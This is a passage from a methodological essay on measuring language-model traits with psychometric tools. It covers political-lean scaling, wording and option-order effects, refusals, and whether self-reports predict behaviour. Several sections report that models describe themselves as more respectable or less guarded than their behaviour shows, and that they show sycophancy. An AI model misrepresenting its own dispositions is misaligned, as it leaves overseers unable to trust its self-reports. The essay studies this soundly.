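Part of the contrast comes from the people in each comparison. The two parties in Congress are far apart, with almost nobody between them, so a respondent who would be well to the left among voters can fall midway between the two parties on a scale of legislators.

In this study, the order of the models changed from one scale to another. A change of comparison group moves the zero and the unit, but it shouldn't change the order. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on bills and cases but among the most liberal on the survey. Phi 3.5 MoE was among the most liberal on bills and among the most conservative on the survey. Nemotron 3 120B was near the centre on cases and far to the left on the survey. Either the scales measure different things or the models' positions depend on the role they play. These three models also refused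 often in the study's tests of wording, so missing answers may explain some of the change.

The items also differ in how clearly they show which side is conservative. The researchers note that the text of a bill or case rarely makes this clear, and that the models' votes on them scatter. This makes a liberal respondent look moderate. Suppose a bill has a = 3 and b = 0 for legislators, so a Democrat at −1 casts the liberal vote 95 per cent of the time. A model with the same views recognises the liberal side on 60 per cent of such bills and guesses on the rest, so it casts the liberal vote 77 per cent of the time. On the legislators' curve, that rate corresponds to −0.4. On survey questions with an obvious direction, the same model would be at −1.

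The bills discriminate less well among models than among legislators, which is the failure that Lewis and Tausanovitch found. The study's checks cover wording and option order but don't compare the curves. A simple test would be to keep only the bills whose direction the models can identify when asked. If the models then moved towards the Democrats, their moderation on the full set would come mostly from guessing.

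On the Supreme Court scale, the models influence the curves more than the justices do, because at most nine justices vote on a case, compared with as many as 40 models. The researchers had no votes from justices for about 300 of the 1,749 cases, so those cases can only show how the models differ from each other. A scale fitted this way may partly reflect differences among models that have little to do with how justices differ.

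The claim that models are especially liberal on civil rights is also doubtful. It is based on the second dimension, which in Congress is usually interpreted as civil rights. The paper describes the upper end of that dimension as conservative, but it also places most of the models above the Republicans and calls them liberal, which is a contradiction.

The models' broad political direction is much more certain than their order or their exact distance from any group of people. No model reached the conservative end of any of the three scales, and all of them were on the Democratic side in the survey, which has the clearest items and the most people.

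### Option order, wording and roles

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the Llama models, came out among the most liberal on both bills and cases. But its answers on bills depended on the order of the options more than any other model's did. The researchers measured this with kappa, which compares two or more sets of answers and allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

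Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama 3.2 1B's kappa was −0.10 on bills and −0.01 on the 2022 survey, so its answers in one order did not predict its answers in another. On court cases its kappa was 0.96, so option order can't explain its position there.

Llama 3.2 1B is one of the most liberal models on the main charts, but a simpler count of agreement puts it at the opposite end. The researchers calculated what share of each party voted the same way as each model in the Congress of 2023–2024, and Llama 3.2 1B was one of the two most Republican-leaning models. Republicans controlled the House and decided which bills reached a vote there, so a habit of voting yea could produce this result. The researchers kept the model on the main charts but left it and three others out of their issue-by-issue results because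 of refusals, instability or order bias.

The researchers tested the effect of wording by asking 92 survey questions with the original instruction to "pretend" to be a voter and with five alternatives. For the 33 models that answered at least half of the questions in every version, the average kappa was 0.77 when the instruction used another verb, such as "imagine", 0.72 when it assigned no role, and 0.62 when the models answered "as an LLM".

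The researchers conclude that the positions are "essentially invariant" to the verb, which is generous. If a model supports half of the proposals, a kappa of 0.77 means that changing one verb changes about one answer in nine. GPT-4o was very stable, with a kappa of 0.96, but Falcon 3's was only 0.52. Kappa also doesn't show whether a position moved, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Scoring each version separately and comparing the positions would show this directly.

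The average also leaves out ten models, including all five Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took a side on about 87 per cent of the questions when told to act as a voter, but on only 2 per cent when the researchers dropped the role, so it has a position on the voters' scale only when it plays a voter.

The researchers accept much of this. They describe the scores as regularities in how models behave in a given role, not as hidden beliefs. On that reading, the survey found that models told to act as American voters mostly act as liberal ones. It did not establish whether those answers reflect a model's own policy preferences or its estimate of how such a voter would typically answer.

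### Before and after tuning

The same study compared three base models, which only predict text, with the chatbot versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. Each version answered each survey question ten times, five of those times with the options reversed, and the researchers used its most common answer.

| Model | Conservative answers, base | Conservative answers, tuned | Shift in 2022 score |
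|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 37% | 20% | 2.9 to the left |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 17% | 1.0 to the left |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 20% | 3.4 to the left |

All three tuned versions landed close to the average strong Democrat. The researchers conclude that tuning introduces the liberal lean or greatly strengthens it.

Tuning might instead have made the models' answers follow an existing lean more consistently. A base model with a mild liberal lean and erratic answers would also score near the centre, and would move left if its answers became less erratic. Llama's base version already gave only 26 per cent conservative answers, so this could explain much of its shift. It is a poor explanation for Qwen, whose base version had almost no lean. The base models' most common answers also agreed closely across the two option orders (above 0.85 on kappa or a similar measure), so the models weren't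 simply choosing by position.

A fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, answered "Support" to every question when that option came first and "Oppose" to every question when that came first. The researchers excluded it. If they had used only one option order, they would have had no reason to, because a model that gives the same answer to every question looks perfectly moderate on a survey with equal numbers of liberal and conservative proposals.

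### What a middling score can mean

Political scientists have long known that a voter can score in the middle by holding moderate views, by holding strong views that offset each other, or by having no real views at all. The deference test can illustrate all three. The version used here again has ten items at a cut-point of −1 and ten at 1, but now five of the items at each cut-point are medical claims and five are historical. The table shows how many of the five items in each group a model would be expected to defer on.

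| Model | Medical, low cut-point | Historical, low cut-point | Medical, high cut-point | Historical, high cut-point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate on both topics (θ = 0) | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Medical θ = 3, historical θ = −3 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 10 |
| Answers at random | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |

Three different kinds of model can all get an estimate of 0. A moderate model's answers depend on the items' cut-points, and a second model's answers depend on their topics. A third model's answers depend on neither, and their pattern will change when the tester repeats the test in another form. To tell the three apart, a tester needs items with varied cut-points, separate scores by topic and at least two forms of the test.

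The 43-model study found many models of the second kind. It scored each issue so that 0 was the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican. Mistral Large scored −0.34 on abortion and −0.46 on immigration but 0.84 on policing. Across all the models, about half of the positions on single issues were left of the average strong Democrat, and about 3 per cent were right of the average strong Republican.

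Some of this variation may be noise, because each issue had only four to eight questions. Immigration had four, and most models scored 0.00, 0.50 or 0.94 on it, so one different answer apparently moves a model about half the distance between the two parties. Changing the verb in a question changes about one answer in nine, so a strong position on a single issue needs checking with a second wording before anyone relies on it.

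The study's measures of inconsistency can't settle the matter. One is the variance of the answers, with conservative answers coded as +1 and liberal answers as −1. It is 1 for an even split and 0 if all the answers point the same way. Models averaged 0.60, strong partisans 0.61 and the median voter 0.79. This variance depends only on the share of conservative answers, so a true moderate who supports mild proposals and rejects radical ones would count as highly inconsistent.

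The other measure is 1 divided by the standard error of θ in a 2PL, with higher values taken to mean more inconsistency. But the standard error depends on where the respondent's θ falls relative to the items, not on whether the answers fit the curve. On the invented test, the measure is 3.4 for a model at θ = 0 and 1.4 for a model at θ = 2, even if both models' answers fit the curve perfectly. Refusals also distort the measure, because a model that skips half of the items has a larger standard error and would therefore count as more consistent.

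The researchers explain that the measure is highest in the middle of the scale because the survey provides most of its information there, so the measure can't distinguish a moderate respondent from a random one. A person-fit statistic such as l_z would be better suited to that.

### Replayed conversations

To see whether the lean appears outside questionnaires, the researchers took 1,019 political conversations between people and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They sent the first political question from each conversation to five newer models. Three other models labelled every reply liberal, conservative or neutral, and the researchers took the majority label. All three labelling models gave usable labels for 883 conversations.

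| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | 23.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | 18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | 12.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 |

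These replies involved no assigned role or forced choice, so they are good evidence that the liberal lean isn't only a product of the survey format. But the lean is much weaker than the survey scores suggest, since most replies from every model were neutral.

The labels are not very reliable, since the judges' average kappa was only 0.38 and each judge came from a company whose model was also being judged. Grok gave more conservative replies than any other model but also many liberal ones, and these offset each other in its total. However, about a third of its conservative labels came from questions about alternative histories in which Nazi Germany did better, where the meaning of a left–right label is unclear.

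In the same study, people also discussed policy proposals with models chosen for their scores on the issue. When the models were instructed to argue a side, 60 per cent of the conversations ended on the side that the model's score indicated. Without that instruction, about half did, which is roughly what chance would give with two possible sides. The issue scores therefore did little to predict how an ordinary conversation would end.

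### Modelling refusals separately

Forcing a model to choose gives it a position even if it would normally decline to take one. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) instead let models respond to 105 statements about economic and social policy in their own words. A second model sorted each reply into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

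They then fitted two response models. The first is a 2PL in which a 1 means the AI model avoided the question, so θ measures avoidance. The second uses only the remaining answers and places them on a left–right scale. It is a generalized partial credit model, which extends the 2PL by giving each step between neighbouring levels of agreement its own cut-point.

The respondents were GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, each in three versions: the ordinary one, one the researchers had trained to be liberal, and one they had trained to be conservative.

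| Version | Avoided, GPT-3.5 | Avoided, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 55.0% |
| Trained liberal | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained conservative | 1.7% | 12.6% |

When the ordinary versions took a stance, their positions fell between those of the two trained versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models mostly avoid the subject and are less biased than earlier studies claimed.

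The refusal result is informative, but the left–right result is weak evidence of balance. GPT-3.5 took a stance on only about eight of the 105 statements in a typical run, and those eight were probably not a random sample. The ends of the scale are models trained to be partisan, so a model between them could still be well to the left of most voters. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are relative to the six versions they tested. They counted 105 runs of each version as 630 respondents in total, although repeated runs of the same version aren't separate respondents.

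The 43-model study also tested both models, with very different results. GPT-3.5 took a side on 98 per cent of the survey questions in that study, even when it answered as an LLM, so the role can't explain why it stopped avoiding political questions. The demand for a one-word answer is the more likely cause. Llama 3.2 1B seemed balanced in free text and strongly liberal on bills, where its answers changed with the order of the options.

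A tester who places models and people on the same scale should fit the refusal stage separately for each group, because a missing answer may have different causes. A person may skip a question about taxes because they haven't thought about it, while a model may skip it because its developer trained it to.

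## Checking the score against behaviour and reporting it

A trait score can have a small standard error and fit its response curve well, yet still be useless for predicting what a model does. The standard error estimates how much the score would change with other items of the same kind, but it doesn't account for the possibility that such items measure something other than the trait. As *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) points out, a language model always gives some response, so a tester can always compute a score, even if the trait doesn't exist.

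If scores and behaviour both have a standard deviation of 1 across a panel of models and correlate at r, behaviour among models with the same score has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Without a test, the best 95 per cent range for a model's behaviour is ±1.96 around the panel's average. A correlation of 0.1 between score and behaviour narrows this range only to ±1.95, a correlation of 0.4 to ±1.80, and a correlation of 0.8 to ±1.18. Adding items to a test that is already precise barely changes these figures.

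The invented deference test is less exposed to this problem than a questionnaire because each item samples whether the model defers, rather than asking it to describe itself. But the items are yes-or-no questions, such as the one about the Great Wall, while real users mention a mistaken belief halfway through a request or insist on it for several turns. A model might behave differently in those cases.

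### Predicting held-out items

The easiest check is to estimate θ from some of the items and predict the answers to the rest. The predictions should beat a baseline that uses only each item's average across the panel. A random split is too easy a test because the model's response habits affect both halves in the same way. Holding out all the items with one keying, or all the items on one topic, is a better test. For example, if a model at θ = 0 has a mild habit of answering yes, its answers to the ten forward-keyed items would predict a score of about 8.2 on the reverse-keyed items, but its actual score would be about 1.8.

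Even a good prediction may show only that the model recognises what the items are about. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight open-weight models a 44-item personality questionnaire. An item's trait explained 49 per cent of the variance in a model's answers, against about 9 per cent expected by chance. They then disguised the items, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share fell to 24 per cent. On a values questionnaire it fell less, from 53 to 43 per cent, and that drop could be due to chance.

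### Agreement with a different method

Two questionnaires can agree because they share a format. Song and colleagues ranked each model's values and personality traits using long and short questionnaires, and the two rankings correlated at 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. They also measured the probability each model assigned to prewritten replies to real users' questions, after human raters linked the replies to values and traits. Rankings based on these probabilities correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only 0.11 to 0.31. The personality figures are rough, since each compares the order of just five traits. People's questionnaire profiles, however, predicted which of the same replies they identified with, so the two methods aren't simply unrelated.

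In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with tests of sexism, racism and morality. Across 17 models, sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47, as theory predicts. But models with lower sexism scores tended to write more stereotyped reference letters, and models with lower racism scores tended to differ more in the neighbourhoods they recommended to Black and white users. Each trait had only one behavioural task, and counting stereotyped words is a narrow measure of sexism. Still, a tester who checked only whether the questionnaires agreed would have considered them validated.

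### Separation from general capability

More capable models know more facts, follow instructions more closely and may recognise a test more easily. Any of these could raise or lower a trait score. A tester should therefore check whether the score predicts behaviour better than a capability index does. The partial correlation between score and behaviour, with capability held constant, is

(r_sb − r_sc r_bc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_bc²)),

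where s is the score, b the behaviour and c the capability. Suppose deference scores and deferring in conversation both correlate at −0.6 with capability. If they correlate with each other at 0.36, the partial correlation is 0, so the test adds nothing to the index. If they correlate at 0.5, it is 0.22.

Differences in capability between models can also make a useful test's scores look unrelated, or even negatively related, to behaviour. Jung and colleagues noticed that larger models within a family tended to get lower racism scores but give more unequal housing advice. Comparing models of similar size would show whether the negative correlation comes from size alone.

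General factors other than capability also need to be ruled out. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* found that a single component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance between 50 models across 45 questionnaires. A new scale may mostly measure this component rather than the trait it is named after.

### A questionnaire written for AI models

Most earlier comparisons of self-report and behaviour used questionnaires written for people. Contreras wrote 240 statements and 60 multiple-choice scenarios about things that language models do, and gave each one 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. Factor analysis of the statements produced five scales:

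- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the task.
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement, which is broader than siding with a user's false claim.
- Guardedness: refusing ambiguous requests or treating them with caution.
- Boldness: being original, confident and opinionated.
- Verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

Each of the 25 models then replied five times to each of 20 casual, realistic prompts, four per factor, giving 2,500 replies. Three language models judged all of the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows correlations across the 25 models, with 95 per cent intervals.

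| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.53 (0.32 to 0.72) | 0.59 (0.06 to 0.86) |
| Deference | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.14 (−0.30 to 0.50) | 0.25 (−0.21 to 0.59) |
| Guardedness | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | −0.11 (−0.43 to 0.12) | 0.63 (0.18 to 0.84) |
| Boldness | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | −0.11 (−0.45 to 0.26) | 0.55 (0.25 to 0.77) |
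| Verbosity | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.20 (−0.12 to 0.49) | 0.53 (0.11 to 0.82) |
| Mean | 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.18) | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.23) | 0.51 (0.28 to 0.66) |

People and AI judges mostly agreed about which models were guarded, bold or verbose, so the models do differ visibly. The models' self-descriptions barely tracked those differences, although every scale had a reliability of at least 0.93. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

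Noise in the human ratings explains only part of the weak correlation between self-reports and ratings. With this much noise, even a perfect self-report would have correlated with the ratings at no more than 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor. Correcting for the noise raises the correlation for verbosity to 0.71 but leaves the other four between −0.18 and 0.26. The result for verbosity isn't clearly a success either, since models with higher self-reported verbosity hardly wrote more words (r = 0.12).

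Twenty-five models are enough to draw a conclusion about the average correlation, but not about most of the individual factors. If a factor's true correlation were 0.40, a study of this size would find it significant only about half the time, and Contreras estimates that an 80 per cent chance would require about 50 models. Responsiveness and boldness could still have moderate correlations with behaviour, and verbosity could have a strong one. The upper limit for guardedness is 0.16, which seems to rule out even a moderate correlation.

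But each rating averages over all 20 prompts, and some of them, such as a request for restaurant tips, give a model little reason to be guarded. On the four prompts written for guardedness, the correlation was 0.35, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. The correlation for responsiveness on the same kind of subset was −0.42. Neither result is firm, because each model had only six to nine ratings on the guardedness prompts and the responsiveness subset was similar. A larger study should concentrate its ratings on prompts where the trait is likely to appear.

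The responsiveness row also shows the risk of using AI judges alone. Self-report correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) and wouldn't be significant after correcting for testing five factors, but a tester with only the AI judges' ratings would have had no reason to doubt the scale.

### Self-report and advice

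In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tied each self-report statement to specific situations. They took 155 statements on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from questionnaires for people and reworded them to be about giving advice, such as recommending that people think before acting. A language model wrote 16 dilemmas for each statement, and human raters kept 2,262 of the 2,480. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human annotators preferred waiting, but Grok 4 said to book.

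All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is weaker than it looks because the two scales have no common zero. The rate of impulsive advice depends on the dilemmas' cut-points, so the same models could have fallen below 50 per cent on a different set. The rankings are better evidence of a mismatch, since a model's self-report often failed to predict how its advice ranked against other models'. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement also didn't reliably go with more advice of that kind. Taubenfeld and colleagues limited the main comparison to dilemmas that divided people, so that an obvious right answer wouldn't hide a model's tendency.

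The models also had to recommend exactly one action in at most two sentences. Without that instruction, most of them often endorsed both options, so the results apply to users who insist on a clear answer. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes choices more consequential by having 20 models carry out the tasks they choose. The models' preferences were similar, so this kind of criterion may do little to distinguish them.

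### What could explain the gap

Better items narrow the gap between scores and behaviour in some conditions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared broad personality items with items about the exact behaviour under test, such as how carefully the model intended to play a card game. When 11 models answered the items and did the task in the same conversation, the specific items correlated with behaviour at 0.22 for risk-taking, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for honesty. The best personality traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07. Studies based on broad traits, such as *The Personality Illusion* (2025), could therefore have missed a link that narrower items would show. But poor items can't explain the whole gap, because Contreras's items were about AI behaviour and Taubenfeld's raters had checked that each dilemma matched its statement.

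A tendency to give the respectable answer fits Contreras's data better than a habit of agreeing does. If models habitually agreed, there should be large differences between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and one-sided scales should give the worst results. But the differences were small, and verbosity, one of the two one-sided scales, matched behaviour best. A tendency to give the respectable answer depends on the content of the items, so balanced keying can't remove it, and it should push all models towards the desirable end. On Contreras's deference scale, which runs from 1 to 5, every model scored below 2. If this explanation is right, disguising the items should also help, and in Song and colleagues' experiment the disguised items did agree better with the reply probabilities.

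If a trait exists only in one context, behaviour in that context shouldn't predict behaviour in another. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by moving the questionnaire to a separate conversation. The correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. A model's sycophancy with the questionnaire in the same conversation didn't predict its sycophancy without it (r = −0.02). The questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict, so a tester should keep the questionnaire and the behavioural task in separate conversations. These correlations compare runs of the same model under different settings, so they don't show whether self-report can rank models.

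If the panel had too few models to detect correlations that are really positive, the intervals would be wide and a larger panel would reveal the correlations. This could still be true for verbosity, responsiveness and boldness. It is a poor explanation for the average correlation in Contreras's study, where the upper end of the interval is 0.18.

Two explanations for the gap between score and behaviour fit the evidence best. Models may describe themselves as more respectable than they are, or the trait may depend on context. Researchers could tell these apart by giving at least 50 models both plain and disguised items, then rating the models' behaviour in two contexts. If respectable answers cause the gap, the disguised items should predict behaviour better than the plain ones in both contexts. If the trait depends on context, behaviour in one context should not predict behaviour in the other.

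### What a report should contain

The systematic review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites an earlier survey of 25 studies. Those studies often overlooked basic requirements such as validity, fair comparison and transparency. Readers can judge a trait score only if the report covers the points below.

| Topic | What to report | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Items and keying | Every item with its scoring direction, and separate forward and reverse scores | A single total, defended by its reliability |
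| Forms | Wordings, option orders, labels, system prompt and reasoning setting | One form for all items |
| Refusals | Rates by item and form, and the score with refusals as all 0 and as all 1 | Missing answers without an explanation |
| Panel | Models, versions, dates and families | A zero described as neutral |
| Curve and priors | The curve, the alternatives tried, and scores under wider and narrower priors | Many item parameters from a few dozen models |
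| Uncertainty | Which sources of error the interval includes | A bare "±" |
| Dependence | Clusters of related items, and residual correlations against a simulated threshold | Paraphrases counted as separate items |
| Stability | Scores in other wordings, languages and months | One test on one day |
| Behaviour | The correlation with behaviour, its interval, the number of models and who rated them | Agreement only with other questionnaires or AI judges |

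The report should state the scoring direction because mistakes in it are easy to make and hard to notice. In an earlier version of the analysis, Contreras failed to reverse some items, and the faulty guardedness score correlated at −0.42 with the corrected one. The earlier version had also reported a positive correlation with behaviour, which disappeared after the correction.

Neutral answers can matter as much as refusals. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the ranking implied by their choices in dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers excluded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Also allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas lowered the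 correlation to near or below zero for many models. Any one of these figures alone could mislead readers about whether stated values predict choices.

### Two claims about the invented model

Suppose the invented model sides with the user on 10 of the 20 items and the tester writes: "The model is moderately deferential (θ = 0.00 ± 0.58) and will accept about half of its users' mistakes." Each part of this claim is wrong or unsupported. Zero is the panel's average, so it doesn't show that the model is moderately deferential. The ±0.58 covers only chance variation in the answers. Answers to 20 yes/no questions about well-known facts don't support a forecast about users' mistakes in general.

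A better report starts with a wider interval that includes error from the forms and the calibration. Suppose the tester spread the items over five forms and calibrated them on 56 models, leaving an error of typical size 0.2 shared by all the cut-points. The error variance is then 0.089 from the answers, 0.05 from the forms and 0.04 from the calibration. The standard error is √0.179, or 0.42, and the interval is ±0.83. Suppose also that human raters judged how often each of the 56 models gave way to mistaken users in ordinary conversations, and that their ratings correlated with the test score at 0.5, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.67.

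The tester could then write: "On 20 yes/no items about facts it knows, in five wordings, the model sided with the mistaken user on five of ten forward-keyed and five of ten reverse-keyed items, and refused none. Its score is at the average of the 56 models tested, with a 95 per cent interval of ±0.83 that includes uncertainty from wording and calibration. Across these models, those with higher scores tended to give way more often in conversation, but the correlation is too weak to predict how any one model will behave."

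The separate scores rule out a model that always says yes, but not one that answers at random, so the tester should also report how often the model takes the same side when the form changes.
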